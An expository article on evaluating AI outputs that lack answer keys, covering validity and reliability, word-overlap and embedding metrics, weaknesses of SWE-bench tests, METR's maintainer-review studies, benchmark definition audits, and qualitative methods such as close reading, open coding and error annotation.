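# Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of AI outputs that are hard to score

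## What makes an output hard to score

Developers evaluate AI outputs to compare models and find faults, and buyers do so to decide whether a system suits their work. Many training methods also need a score for each output. The answer to a sum is easy to score because it can be checked against an answer key. There is no such key for medical advice, an essay, a research plan or code that other people must maintain. These outputs can be good in one respect and poor in another, and no single number obviously captures how good they are.

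Whether an output is easy to check matters more as models improve. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the solution. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a news report on work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "verification gap". *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

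### Reaching a judgement and recording it

People often sort evaluations into "quantitative" and "qualitative", but these terms combine two distinctions. An evaluator can reach a judgement by following a fixed procedure that any person or machine could carry out with the same result, or by reading the output and using discernment. The evaluator can then record either kind of judgement as a number or in words. All four combinations exist, and a single change to a program can be evaluated in all four ways.

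Both fixed procedures and discernment can produce either numbers or words. A test suite, which is a set of small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones, follows a fixed procedure and produces a number, such as 24 of 26 tests passed. A linter, a program that scans code for known bad patterns, also follows a fixed procedure but produces words, such as "unused variable in line 40". An experienced maintainer who reads the change uses discernment, and might record it as a number by rating readability 2 out of 5. The maintainer might also record it in words, writing that the fix works but copies logic from another file, so the next person to change one copy will probably forget the other.

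The 2 out of 5 causes most of the confusion, because it looks like the 24 out of 26 and a spreadsheet can average both. *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (Sadler, 1989), writing about how teachers grade, defines a qualitative judgement as one that a person makes directly and that nobody can reduce to a formula for a non-expert to apply. If numbers appear at all, the judge assigns them after judging, so the 2 out of 5 would count as a qualitative judgement. The similar term "qualitative assessment" means a judgement recorded in words, stating what is good or bad in an output, where and why. A holistic judgement, which is one overall verdict without a list of criteria, can be recorded as a number or in words.

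### From a target quality to a number

The target quality is what the evaluator wants to know about an output, such as whether advice is safe for a particular patient or whether code will be easy to change next year. A metric is a fixed procedure that turns an output into a number. Since few target qualities can be measured directly, evaluators usually measure a proxy, which is something observable that stands in for the target quality. Passed tests are a proxy for working code, and a user's thumbs-up is a proxy for helpfulness. Wherever the proxy and the target quality differ, metric gaming is possible, which means raising the score without raising the target quality.

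Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the steps from a concept to a number, using a scheme from the social sciences. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator starts with a "background concept", which covers everything people might mean by demeaning text. The evaluator then narrows it to an explicit definition that specifies the groups, the sense of "demeaning" and the observable signs of it, such as text that likens a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The next step is to build an instrument, for instance written guidelines and a team of annotators who count each sign. Applying the instrument to a set of outputs yields the measurements, here a sum of counts. Part of the concept can be lost at every step. For example, a text full of slurs could score zero if the list of signs left out common slurs, an omission that Wallach and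 colleagues say a colleague might notice when looking over the list.

That zero would be a failure of validity, which is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it about the target quality. In 1955, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl wrote about tests that claim to measure an attribute nobody can measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies their point to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models. A benchmark for "reasoning" measures performance on some tasks, and any conclusion about a model's reasoning is an inference from that performance. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise complains that claims about what an AI system can do often don't match what the benchmark measured.

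*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes one part of validity as whether an evaluation covers everything it claims to measure or only an easily measured subset. This part matters especially for hard-to-score outputs. Measuring only the subset is always tempting because, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, benchmarks favour tasks that can be specified precisely and graded automatically.

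Theorists disagree about whether validity is a property of a test or of the interpretation or use of its score, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts the two accounts. The second is more useful here because the same test result can support one conclusion better than another. Suppose the programmer repairs the code from the earlier example and it now passes all 26 tests. That result is strong evidence that the code behaves correctly on those inputs but weak evidence that a project should adopt it.

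Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same output agree. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, distinguishes agreement between graders from the consistency of one grader's marks on different occasions. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since judges can agree with each other and all be wrong. Sadler (1989) imagines a program that compares two essays by their frequency of commas and their proportions of prepositions and uncommon words. The program would give the same result every time, but hardly anyone would accept that result as a measure of which essay was better. Sadler thought assessors should attend to validity first when the aim is to diagnose and improve a piece of work.

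An output is verifiable if a fixed procedure, such as a test suite or an answer key, can check whether it is correct. Software documentation is not verifiable in this sense. METR's *Research Update* notes that test cases for it are hard to write because it is usually free-form prose.

### Where the resistance comes from

Many tasks have no single best answer, and Sadler calls these "divergent". If two students write essays on the causes of the First World War, one may write about railway timetables and the other about the alliance system. The essays may share hardly a sentence and both deserve top marks. An answer key would have to contain every good essay in advance, because one excellent essay could score badly if it were marked against another.

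Qualities can also conflict. A leaflet for someone starting a blood thinner should be complete and short, but each rare side effect it lists makes it easier to miss the important warning to go to hospital if bleeding won't stop. Sadler describes criteria of this kind as interlocking, since changing a piece's vocabulary may also change its tone. Work with several qualities isn't always hard to score, though. In 2009 Sadler set aside a class of technical work that assessors judge on whether a solution works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles awkward cases. They can measure each of these directly and combine the results by arithmetic, and if nothing else about the work has value, those measurements fully determine its quality. The leaflet is harder to score because nobody has decided how much brevity to give up to include a side effect.

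Quality also depends on the reader. The same explanation of a blood thinner may suit a pharmacist but be useless to a frightened eighty-year-old patient. Sadler distinguishes sharp criteria, by which something is either correct or incorrect, from fuzzy ones such as originality, which are matters of degree and have no fixed meaning outside their context. Wallach and colleagues add that people may disagree about what an abstract concept means across uses, cultures and languages, so an evaluator has to re-establish an instrument's validity in each new setting.

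Some defects will be missing from any checklist an evaluator writes beforehand. Suppose a company has a model draft a condolence letter to a customer's widow, and the letter ends by asking her to rate the service. Any reader would find the request inappropriate, but hardly anyone would have thought to rule it out in a checklist. Sadler calls such unstated standards latent criteria, which a competent judge doesn't think about until something in the work brings them to mind. He collected at least 50 criteria for judging written composition from published sources, and he knew the list was incomplete.

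Any rubric, a written set of criteria for judging an output, may not fully capture what makes the output good. In a later paper, Sadler proposed a demanding test of whether the criteria are sufficient. An assessor looks for work that is plainly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, and for work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. If nobody can find or make either kind, the criteria cover what "quality" means for that task.

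The quality of some other outputs becomes clear only later. Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example. The result may take years to arrive, and even then it is poor evidence of whether the plan was good, because sensible projects can fail and others can succeed by luck. Similarly, the maintainability of code becomes clear when someone has to change it. An evaluator who needs a verdict before then has to rely on early signs of how the output will turn out.

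When an output is hard to score, there is often no way to check one judgement of it except with another judgement. Sadler (1989) argues that a second reader is not an independent method, even if the two readers never speak, because both reach their verdicts the same way. A second reader can catch a careless mistake, but if both readers share a blind spot, their agreement will hide it.

### Difficulty and taste are different problems

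An output that is hard to produce can be easy to score, and vice versa. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm every step, though not whether the theorem was worth proving. Most people could write a two-sentence apology to a customer, but no procedure can determine whether it is good.

A task can seem impossible to score simply because models do it badly. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a task in which models had to reproduce a piece of research. The earliest models got nowhere near a correct result, so an automatic check would have had nothing to score, and an observer could have concluded that the task couldn't be verified. It therefore helps to consider whether a competent attempt could be checked before calling a task impossible to check.

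Judging a hard-to-score output involves more than taste. If a chatbot tells a man with crushing chest pain and a numb left arm to lie down and see how he feels in the morning, physicians can agree without an answer key that this is dangerous, and they can say why. Sadler held that people frequently make, share and broadly agree on qualitative judgements. He asserted this rather than demonstrating it, so how far it holds has to be checked for each kind of output. Whether the chatbot should sound brisk or warm is closer to taste, since a patient who prefers brisk isn't making a mistake.

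An output is hard to score when competent readers can recognise and explain what makes it better or worse, but no fixed procedure fully captures those qualities.

### Three borderline cases

A translation is hard to score, although parts of it can be verified. A program can check that names and figures were carried over correctly, and anyone would call a dropped "not" in a contract an error. But a good translation may share few words with the reference translation. Even for the English word "you", a German translator has to choose between the familiar "du" and the formal "Sie", and the right choice depends on who is speaking to whom.

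Whether a bug fix that passes its tests is hard to score depends on the target quality. If the evaluator wants to know whether the program now behaves correctly on the tested inputs, the fix is a verifiable output. If the question is whether the project should accept the fix, passing the tests is not enough, and maintainers do reject code that passes. One programming task in METR's study, for example, involves a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. Its 26 tests all concern behaviour, such as whether the function takes three arguments and whether it returns "hel" when asked for the first three characters of "hello". METR's reviewers looked separately at documentation, formatting and test coverage. They also had a category that left room for latent criteria, covering other faults that might keep a change out, such as verbose or brittle code.

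A philosophical argument is the hardest of the three to place, because competent people may never agree on the conclusion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, avoid this problem by having experts rate arguments against a stated position, so the experts don't have to judge the position itself. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* explains that in such fields it is easier to judge an argument in its context than to judge the final conclusion.

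A fixed procedure can still do part of the scoring. Cooper and colleagues ask one copy of a model how probable a claim is, and another copy how probable it is that this claim and a second one are both true. The second probability should never be higher than the first. If it is, there is reason to distrust the model's reasoning on the subject. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is good, since a set of false beliefs can be consistent. A competent reader still has to decide whether an objection damages the position it attacks.

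## Automatic scores and what they leave out

A program produces an automatic score by applying a metric to an output, without any reader. For text, the program usually compares the output with a reference, a version someone has already accepted as good. For code, it runs the output and checks the results. Both methods can score thousands of outputs at very little cost, but they miss faults a competent reader would notice.

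### Counting shared words

BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, counts how many of the words and short word sequences in a translation also occur in a professional human translation. Matching single words suggests that the content is there, and matching longer sequences suggests that the text reads fluently. A translation containing only a few safe words could otherwise score well, so BLEU penalizes brevity. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) applies a similar idea to summaries, counting the word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. It emphasizes how much of the human text also appears in the machine's summary.

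Suppose the reference for a line of medical advice is "The patient should not take aspirin". One model writes "The patient should take aspirin", which is the opposite advice even though every word occurs in the reference. Another writes "This patient must avoid aspirin", which is correct but shares only two words with the reference.

| | "The patient should take aspirin" | "This patient must avoid aspirin" |
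|---|---|---|
| Its words that occur in the reference | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Reference words that it contains | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Its pairs of neighbouring words that occur in the reference | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Advice | Dangerous | Correct |

The first row is the simplest component of BLEU, and the second is the simplest form of ROUGE. The full BLEU formula multiplies the results for sequences of one, two, three and four words. Neither sentence shares a four-word sequence with the reference, so each would score zero on its own. But BLEU is meant to score a whole set of sentences, and it adds up their matches before multiplying. When the matches are combined this way, the dangerous sentence helps the score more than the correct one does.

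Word overlap is a proxy for shared meaning, and it gives "not" no more weight than "the". Researchers adopted it because it tracked human judgements of quality over a large set of translations, but the average is a poor guide to any one sentence. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a US emergency call centre that had begun to use machine translation for text messages to 911. The supplier had given the staff no evaluation data, and Court and colleagues add that even a published score might have misled them. Professionals learn from long experience what translation quality to expect from a given score, while a novice may assume that a high score rules out critical errors.

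Word matching also works better in some languages than in others. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. They warn that BLEU, ROUGE and exact matching can be poor proxies for quality in languages where words take many grammatical forms or spelling isn't standardised, because two valid answers may look quite different.

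### Comparing meanings

Some later metrics compare meanings instead of words. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The metric then calculates how close the two lists are. In principle, this can give a correct paraphrase a high score even when it shares no words with the original, as with "must avoid" and "should not take".

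*The Invisible Gap*, a November 2026 study of Indian languages by Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, found that these metrics have serious gaps of their own. Hundreds of millions of Indians type their languages in Latin letters, so a Hindi speaker might write "aap kaise hain" for "how are you?". The researchers had four models rewrite 142 English question-and-answer pairs in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. They then used two embedding metrics, BGE-M3 and BERTScore, to compare each romanised answer with the English original. Native speakers, one for each language, also gave 72 of the answers a score out of 12 for qualities such as naturalness, grammar and usability.

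Some of the worst failures got the best automatic scores. For one Telugu item, the model Qwen3.5-35B returned the English text instead of rewriting it. The copy scored a perfect 1.00 on BGE-M3 because it was identical to the original, but the native speaker gave it 0 out of 12. The same model's real attempts at romanised Telugu averaged 0.67. Gemini 2.5-flash answers with whole paragraphs in native script, which the instructions prohibited, still scored between 0.80 and 0.84. Even an empty answer scored about 0.42 on BERTScore.

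A few lines of code can detect an empty answer, an exact copy or a letter from the wrong alphabet, as long as someone thinks to check for them. Sharma and colleagues wrote rules that gave such answers zero. Other faults were harder to turn into a rule. The raters found that some answers read like English sentences with Indian words dropped in, and often described Gemini's answers as too formal for casual conversation.

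Once the rules had assigned the zeros, BGE-M3 ranked the four models in the same order as the native speakers, while BERTScore swapped the bottom two. The metrics were less accurate about the size of the differences. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only 0.004 apart on BGE-M3, so a buyer might have treated them as interchangeable, but the native speakers scored GPT-5.5 higher by 1.43 points out of 12.

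Sharma and colleagues describe that as a 357-fold underestimate, but the figure isn't meaningful because it divides points on a 12-point scale by points on a scale that runs to 1. The two averages also come from different samples, since the metrics covered every answer while the raters saw a set chosen partly to include likely failures. Each language had only one rater, so we don't know how closely a second speaker would have agreed about naturalness. The copied answers are much stronger evidence, because one rater is enough to establish that an English sentence isn't Telugu.

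### What passing a test suite establishes

Test suites avoid the problem of wording because two programs with almost no lines in common can both pass. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench. As *Probe to Generate* (2026) explains, each SWE-bench task combines a problem report from a real software project with the fix that a developer wrote and the tests that came with that fix. The model receives the report and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that people have checked.

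The developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may be bad at telling right from wrong among the other fixes a model might try. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has to send a database password to another program that accepts only text. The correct fix converts the password to text first. The only password in the original test was "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that skipped the conversion passed. They would all have failed on a password stored as a number.

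To find out how common this is, Yu and colleagues used a language model to write more tests. Some of the new tests ran parts of the code that the original tests never reached. For others, the model wrote incorrect patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote tests to catch them. The researchers reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from 30 leading systems. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, about one in five.

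*Probe to Generate* describes a related weakness in a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The fix changes the output of one function, so a second function, which processes web addresses, must change too. The developer's tests check only the first function, so a patch can fix the visible symptom and pass while leaving the second function broken.

A correct patch can also fail a test. Yu and colleagues assume that any correct patch must pass the original tests, but OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) gives reason to doubt this. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

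OpenAI encouraged developers to move to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. OpenAI then reviewed SWE-Bench Pro too. It withdrew its endorsement after judging many of the tasks too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

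Passing a test shows only that an output works on the inputs someone thought to include, and a valid output may fail because the test's author didn't foresee it.

### Comparing tests with maintainers

A project may decline to merge a change (add it to its official code) even if the change passes the tests. METR has run two studies of how much difference this makes.

The smaller study is the August 2025 *Research Update* that included the emoji task. METR gave 18 tasks from two open-source projects to an agent, a program that lets a model (here Claude 3.7 Sonnet) work through a task step by step. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting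 or similar problems. One of the four also had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing change up to standard. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so the agent's work could still have saved time. These were rough estimates by people who didn't maintain the projects. Both projects were also large and mature, with stricter standards than most software has to meet.

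METR published a much stronger study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted the change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason when they didn't accept it.

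METR made two allowances for the models. It removed stray debugging files from the patches, and it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. On the other hand, the maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks that projects normally use. METR told them instead that the changes had passed an automatic grader.

Maintainers don't always agree about what is ready to merge, so a raw rejection rate would be hard to interpret. METR therefore mixed in 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human changes about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they were close to accepting the rest.

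METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68% baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their verdicts.

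The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to turn down an acceptable change from a model as one from a person. If some of them recognised the old human changes, the 68% could be slightly too high and the true gap slightly smaller than 24 points. But one strict reviewer can't explain the gap, since it appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

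The maintainers' reasons show that the tests missed functional failures as well as poor style. METR sorted all but a small share of the rejections into poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the problem. Poor code quality included verbosity and disregard for the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour can't detect. But the maintainers also rejected changes that had passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. These were more common with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the maintainers accepted more of the newer model's changes. The acceptance rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

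METR thinks better prompting would remove many of the faults and doesn't claim that models are incapable of meeting the standard. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. The study also covers only part of one benchmark.

The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that led the field when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

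The models are also old by now; the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's more recent evaluations of public models. Newsroom America reports that these models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. But designing an evaluation is very different from fixing a bug, so we can't infer much from this about how many passing patches a maintainer would reject today.

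A maintainer's acceptance is only a proxy for good code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and found that the odds of a later repair were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed repair looked almost the same as the others.

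Rejections can also be misleading. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent-submitted changes and found that some rejections had more to do with the project's review process than with any failure by the agent. METR's 24 points are therefore the difference between two proxies. The maintainers' verdict is the better proxy for deciding whether a project should adopt a change, because it covers the code's behaviour and much that tests can't check.

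### Benchmarks that don't define their target

In METR's study, the target quality was at least clear, namely whether the project would accept the change. Many benchmarks are vaguer about their target. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks drawn from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded what each benchmark's designers claimed to measure, the tasks and scoring they used, and what they concluded.

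About 22% of the benchmarks did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. So only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that their scores were valid.

When a benchmark doesn't define what it measures, it is easy to draw conclusions that its scores don't support. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. Its designers also described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning", but the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic too, so the score doesn't isolate reasoning. The choice of questions can also lead to unsupported conclusions. An exam that bans calculators uses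 numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model handles harder numbers.

Most of the benchmarks used scoring that is easy to automate. Exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the expected one, made up at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of them. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of the others couldn't tell whether a small lead was more than chance.

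The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences, and it stops at 2024. One expert assessed most of the papers alone. A second expert checked a sample of 46, and the two agreed only moderately, so a figure like 47.8% depends partly on who was judging. Experts would probably agree more easily on whether a paper contains a definition than on whether that definition is contested.

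### Where automatic scores work well

Automatic scores are still worth having. Once someone has written a test suite, anyone can rerun it in minutes at almost no cost, and every system is tested the same way. A developer who changes a model every day can't ask four maintainers to review hundreds of patches after each change. If a score that has held steady for weeks suddenly drops, something has probably broken, even if the score is a poor measure of overall quality.

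Automatic scores are also often right about which of two systems is better. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike a thermometer, measures of AI capability lack a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement. In Lewis's view, a higher benchmark score is still some evidence that a model is better at the underlying skill, but it doesn't show how much better. The romanised text study fits this view, since BGE-M3 got the order right but the distances wrong.

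Rankings become unreliable when scores are close. In Yu and colleagues' study, the top five coding systems originally scored between 76.4% and 78.8%. Under the stronger tests, the leader dropped to fifth place and the third-place system dropped to eighth. The top four systems' scores fell by 12 to 16.6 points, so a lead of two or three points on the original tests meant very little.

A score can also rank systems wrongly when one of them is unusually weak at something the score doesn't measure. METR estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, judging success first by the tests and then by the maintainers' verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first both ways, although its figure fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. GPT-5 came second by the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last by the maintainers' verdicts, at 2 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, but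 GPT-5's drop is consistent with its poor marks for code quality.

An automatic ranking is most trustworthy when the gap between systems is wide, they have similar weaknesses and nobody has been trying to raise the score for its own sake. For a single output, a well-made test suite is better at ruling work out than at approving it. METR had maintainers review a small number of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they found a valid solution for only one task. OpenAI found far more faulty tests, but it searched tasks that models kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to be found. A team can therefore use tests to discard most bad patches and save its maintainers' time for the ones that pass, but someone should check the test if good models keep failing the same task.

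## Qualitative methods, what each shows and where each fails

Someone has to read the outputs that pass the automatic checks. A reader can write a critique of a whole output, sort many critiques by type of fault, or mark errors in the text itself. An expert can also question the system and follow up on odd answers. All of these methods rely on the evaluator's judgment and start with words rather than numbers, although evaluators often count the results later.

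### Close reading with a written critique

The reader first works out what the output is for and who will use it, then reads all of it before judging any part. On a second reading, they check claims against any available sources and note what is good or bad, quoting the passage and explaining why it matters. A comment like "the dose comes after the side effects, so a worried parent may miss it" is more useful than "unclear", because a developer can act on it and another reader can dispute it.

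Many people who build with language models begin evaluating them by reading their outputs. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 researchers who used models for open-ended tasks such as story writing and empathetic conversation. Eight said they often started with automatic metrics, but the metrics rarely suited the task. One asked how anybody could measure an empathetic reaction. Another had a model write stories about a boy and his pet, and noticed that the plots varied but the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido. She wasn't sure whether to call such stories similar, and nobody can build a metric for variety until someone decides. The researchers found informal reading more productive than formalising a benchmark too early.

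The researchers also distrusted single outputs, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. One recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in search of rare behaviour. Many of the others sampled five to ten outputs and found even those overwhelming to read together. Reif and colleagues built a diagram that merges many outputs and tested it on crowdworkers. The diagram made them 12 percentage points more accurate at judging which of two sets was more varied, but people who read a plain list did better on questions about details.

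Ten of the 13 interviewees were PhD students, so their habits may not be typical of industry. But van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found similar habits among 19 practitioners in fields such as healthcare, law and education. These teams relied on informal "vibe checks", which van der Maden and colleagues consider a necessary response to unpredictable models. The checks let them describe a fault but not identify whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused it, so they didn't know what to fix.

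*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) shows what an expert reader can add to automatic measures. Baluta gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German, three times each, which produced 216 replies. Programs measured each reply's length, layout and overlap in wording with the English replies. Baluta, who has 12 years' experience of assessing language proficiency, then read the replies to five of the prompts.

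The programs measured real differences between the replies, but a person had to interpret them. French replies averaged 266 words and German ones 205. When the prompt asked for a paragraph about a rainy city, the Romanian replies shared less wording with the English than any others in the study. Baluta judged them to be good Romanian prose, with umbrellas blooming like mushrooms after rain, so she didn't take the low overlap as a sign of poor translation. When the prompt asked how to honour an elderly relative who had died, the similarity scores were unremarkable, but Baluta noticed that the Romanian replies left out Orthodox customs such as coliva, a dish of boiled wheat served at memorials. Comparing the wording couldn't have revealed this gap, because none of the replies in any language mentioned these customs.

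Baluta's observations are stronger than the explanations for them. One prompt asked what to do after "they" said it would be better not to come, without explaining who "they" were. The German replies asked for clarification all three times, which Baluta attributes to a German preference for precision, but three replies to one prompt can't establish that. Baluta also contradicts itself about the Spanish replies to this prompt, saying in one place that they resolve the ambiguity without saying so and give practical advice, and in another that they set out several interpretations and ask for more information. Even a specific, expert critique can be wrong, and a single reader has nobody else to catch the mistakes. Baluta was the only reader, and acknowledges that official assessments typically require two.

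### Open coding

Fifty critiques are hard to use directly, but open coding turns them into a list of the kinds of fault they describe. Open coding comes from grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967. Researchers using grounded theory draw their categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of coding. In open coding, the reader attaches a short label, called a code, to each incident. In axial coding, the reader groups the codes into categories and looks for relations between them, such as one fault causing another. In theoretical coding, the reader combines the categories into a single account of what is happening. Throughout, the reader compares new material with the existing categories and merges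 or splits them as needed. The reader stops at "saturation", when new material no longer adds categories.

Suppose a tenant in England asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who is keeping her deposit to repaint the flat. Five readers criticise the answer in these invented notes.

| Reader's note | Code | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Sends her to court. Never mentions the free dispute service." | Omits the free option | Better advice left out |
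| 2. "Doesn't ask how long she lived there, which affects whether worn paint is her problem." | Doesn't ask length of tenancy | Advice given without the facts |
| 3. "Tells her she will win. Nobody could know that without seeing the flat." | Promises a win | Advice given without the facts |
| 4. "Three paragraphs on the history of deposit law before any advice." | Advice comes after background | Useful part hard to find |
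| 5. "The letter to the landlord is good, but it's right at the end." | Useful letter comes last | Useful part hard to find |
| 5, continued. "It says she left the flat spotless. She never said so." | Invents condition of flat | Advice given without the facts |

A coder might at first file "promises a win" under tone and "invents condition of flat" under factual errors. Comparing the two shows that in both cases the model needed information about the flat and answered without it. The missing question about the tenancy belongs in the same group. Three of the six codes therefore suggest the same fix, which is to have the model ask about the flat before it advises. An average rating of 5 out of 10 wouldn't have suggested that fix, and it would have hidden the good letter.

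The fourth note still added a category, so the coder would go on to critiques of other answers until several batches in a row added no new categories. Longer material needs more structured notes. In *AgentRx* (2026), annotators read step-by-step records of AI agents and wrote down the step at which each failure happened, a concrete code and the reason. They then identified the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered.

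Open coding tends to fail when a category is so convenient that people stop examining the cases they put in it. Lu and colleagues used language models to code agents' records from three benchmarks, then compared the results with categories that experts had drawn up from about 500 records per benchmark. The experts had used one label, "inefficient plan", for faults that needed different fixes. The models also found a kind of failure the experts had not listed, in which an agent announces a change of plan and never carries it out.

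The models' categories covered between 74% and 91% of the experts' categories, so the models missed some too. Another model, GPT-5, judged the matches. On one benchmark, only 58% of the experts' explanations of individual failures had a match. Lu and colleagues recommend treating model-generated categories as hypotheses for people to review. The gaps on both sides also suggest that saturation doesn't establish completeness, since a list can stop growing because the coder has stopped noticing new things.

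### Marking errors in the text

Error annotation ties each complaint to particular words. The organisers write a guide that defines each type of error with examples. Annotators practise on the same few texts and discuss where they disagreed. Each annotator then marks every faulty passage in the texts being evaluated and records its type, its severity or both.

The method is well established in translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares two versions of it. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators record the type and severity of each error, and a formula adds up penalties of 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators record only the severity of each error and then choose an overall score themselves.

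The marks show where a translation went wrong and how, and anyone can check them against the original. The total is less informative because it can rank a dangerous translation above a safe one. A translation that drops the "not" from "should not take aspirin" has one major error and a penalty of 5, while a safe translation with six clumsy phrases has a penalty of 6.

Annotators also mark different errors. Almaghout and colleagues compared people who had independently annotated the same English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. They scored the match between two annotators from 0 to 1, counting any overlap between two marks, even a single character. The average was 0.51. When the marks also had to agree on severity, it was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The score for agreeing that a passage had no errors was only 0.10. The passages were several paragraphs long,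 so one annotator could easily find a small flaw in a passage that another had marked as error-free. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors matter more as translation improves, because they become the main difference between the best systems.

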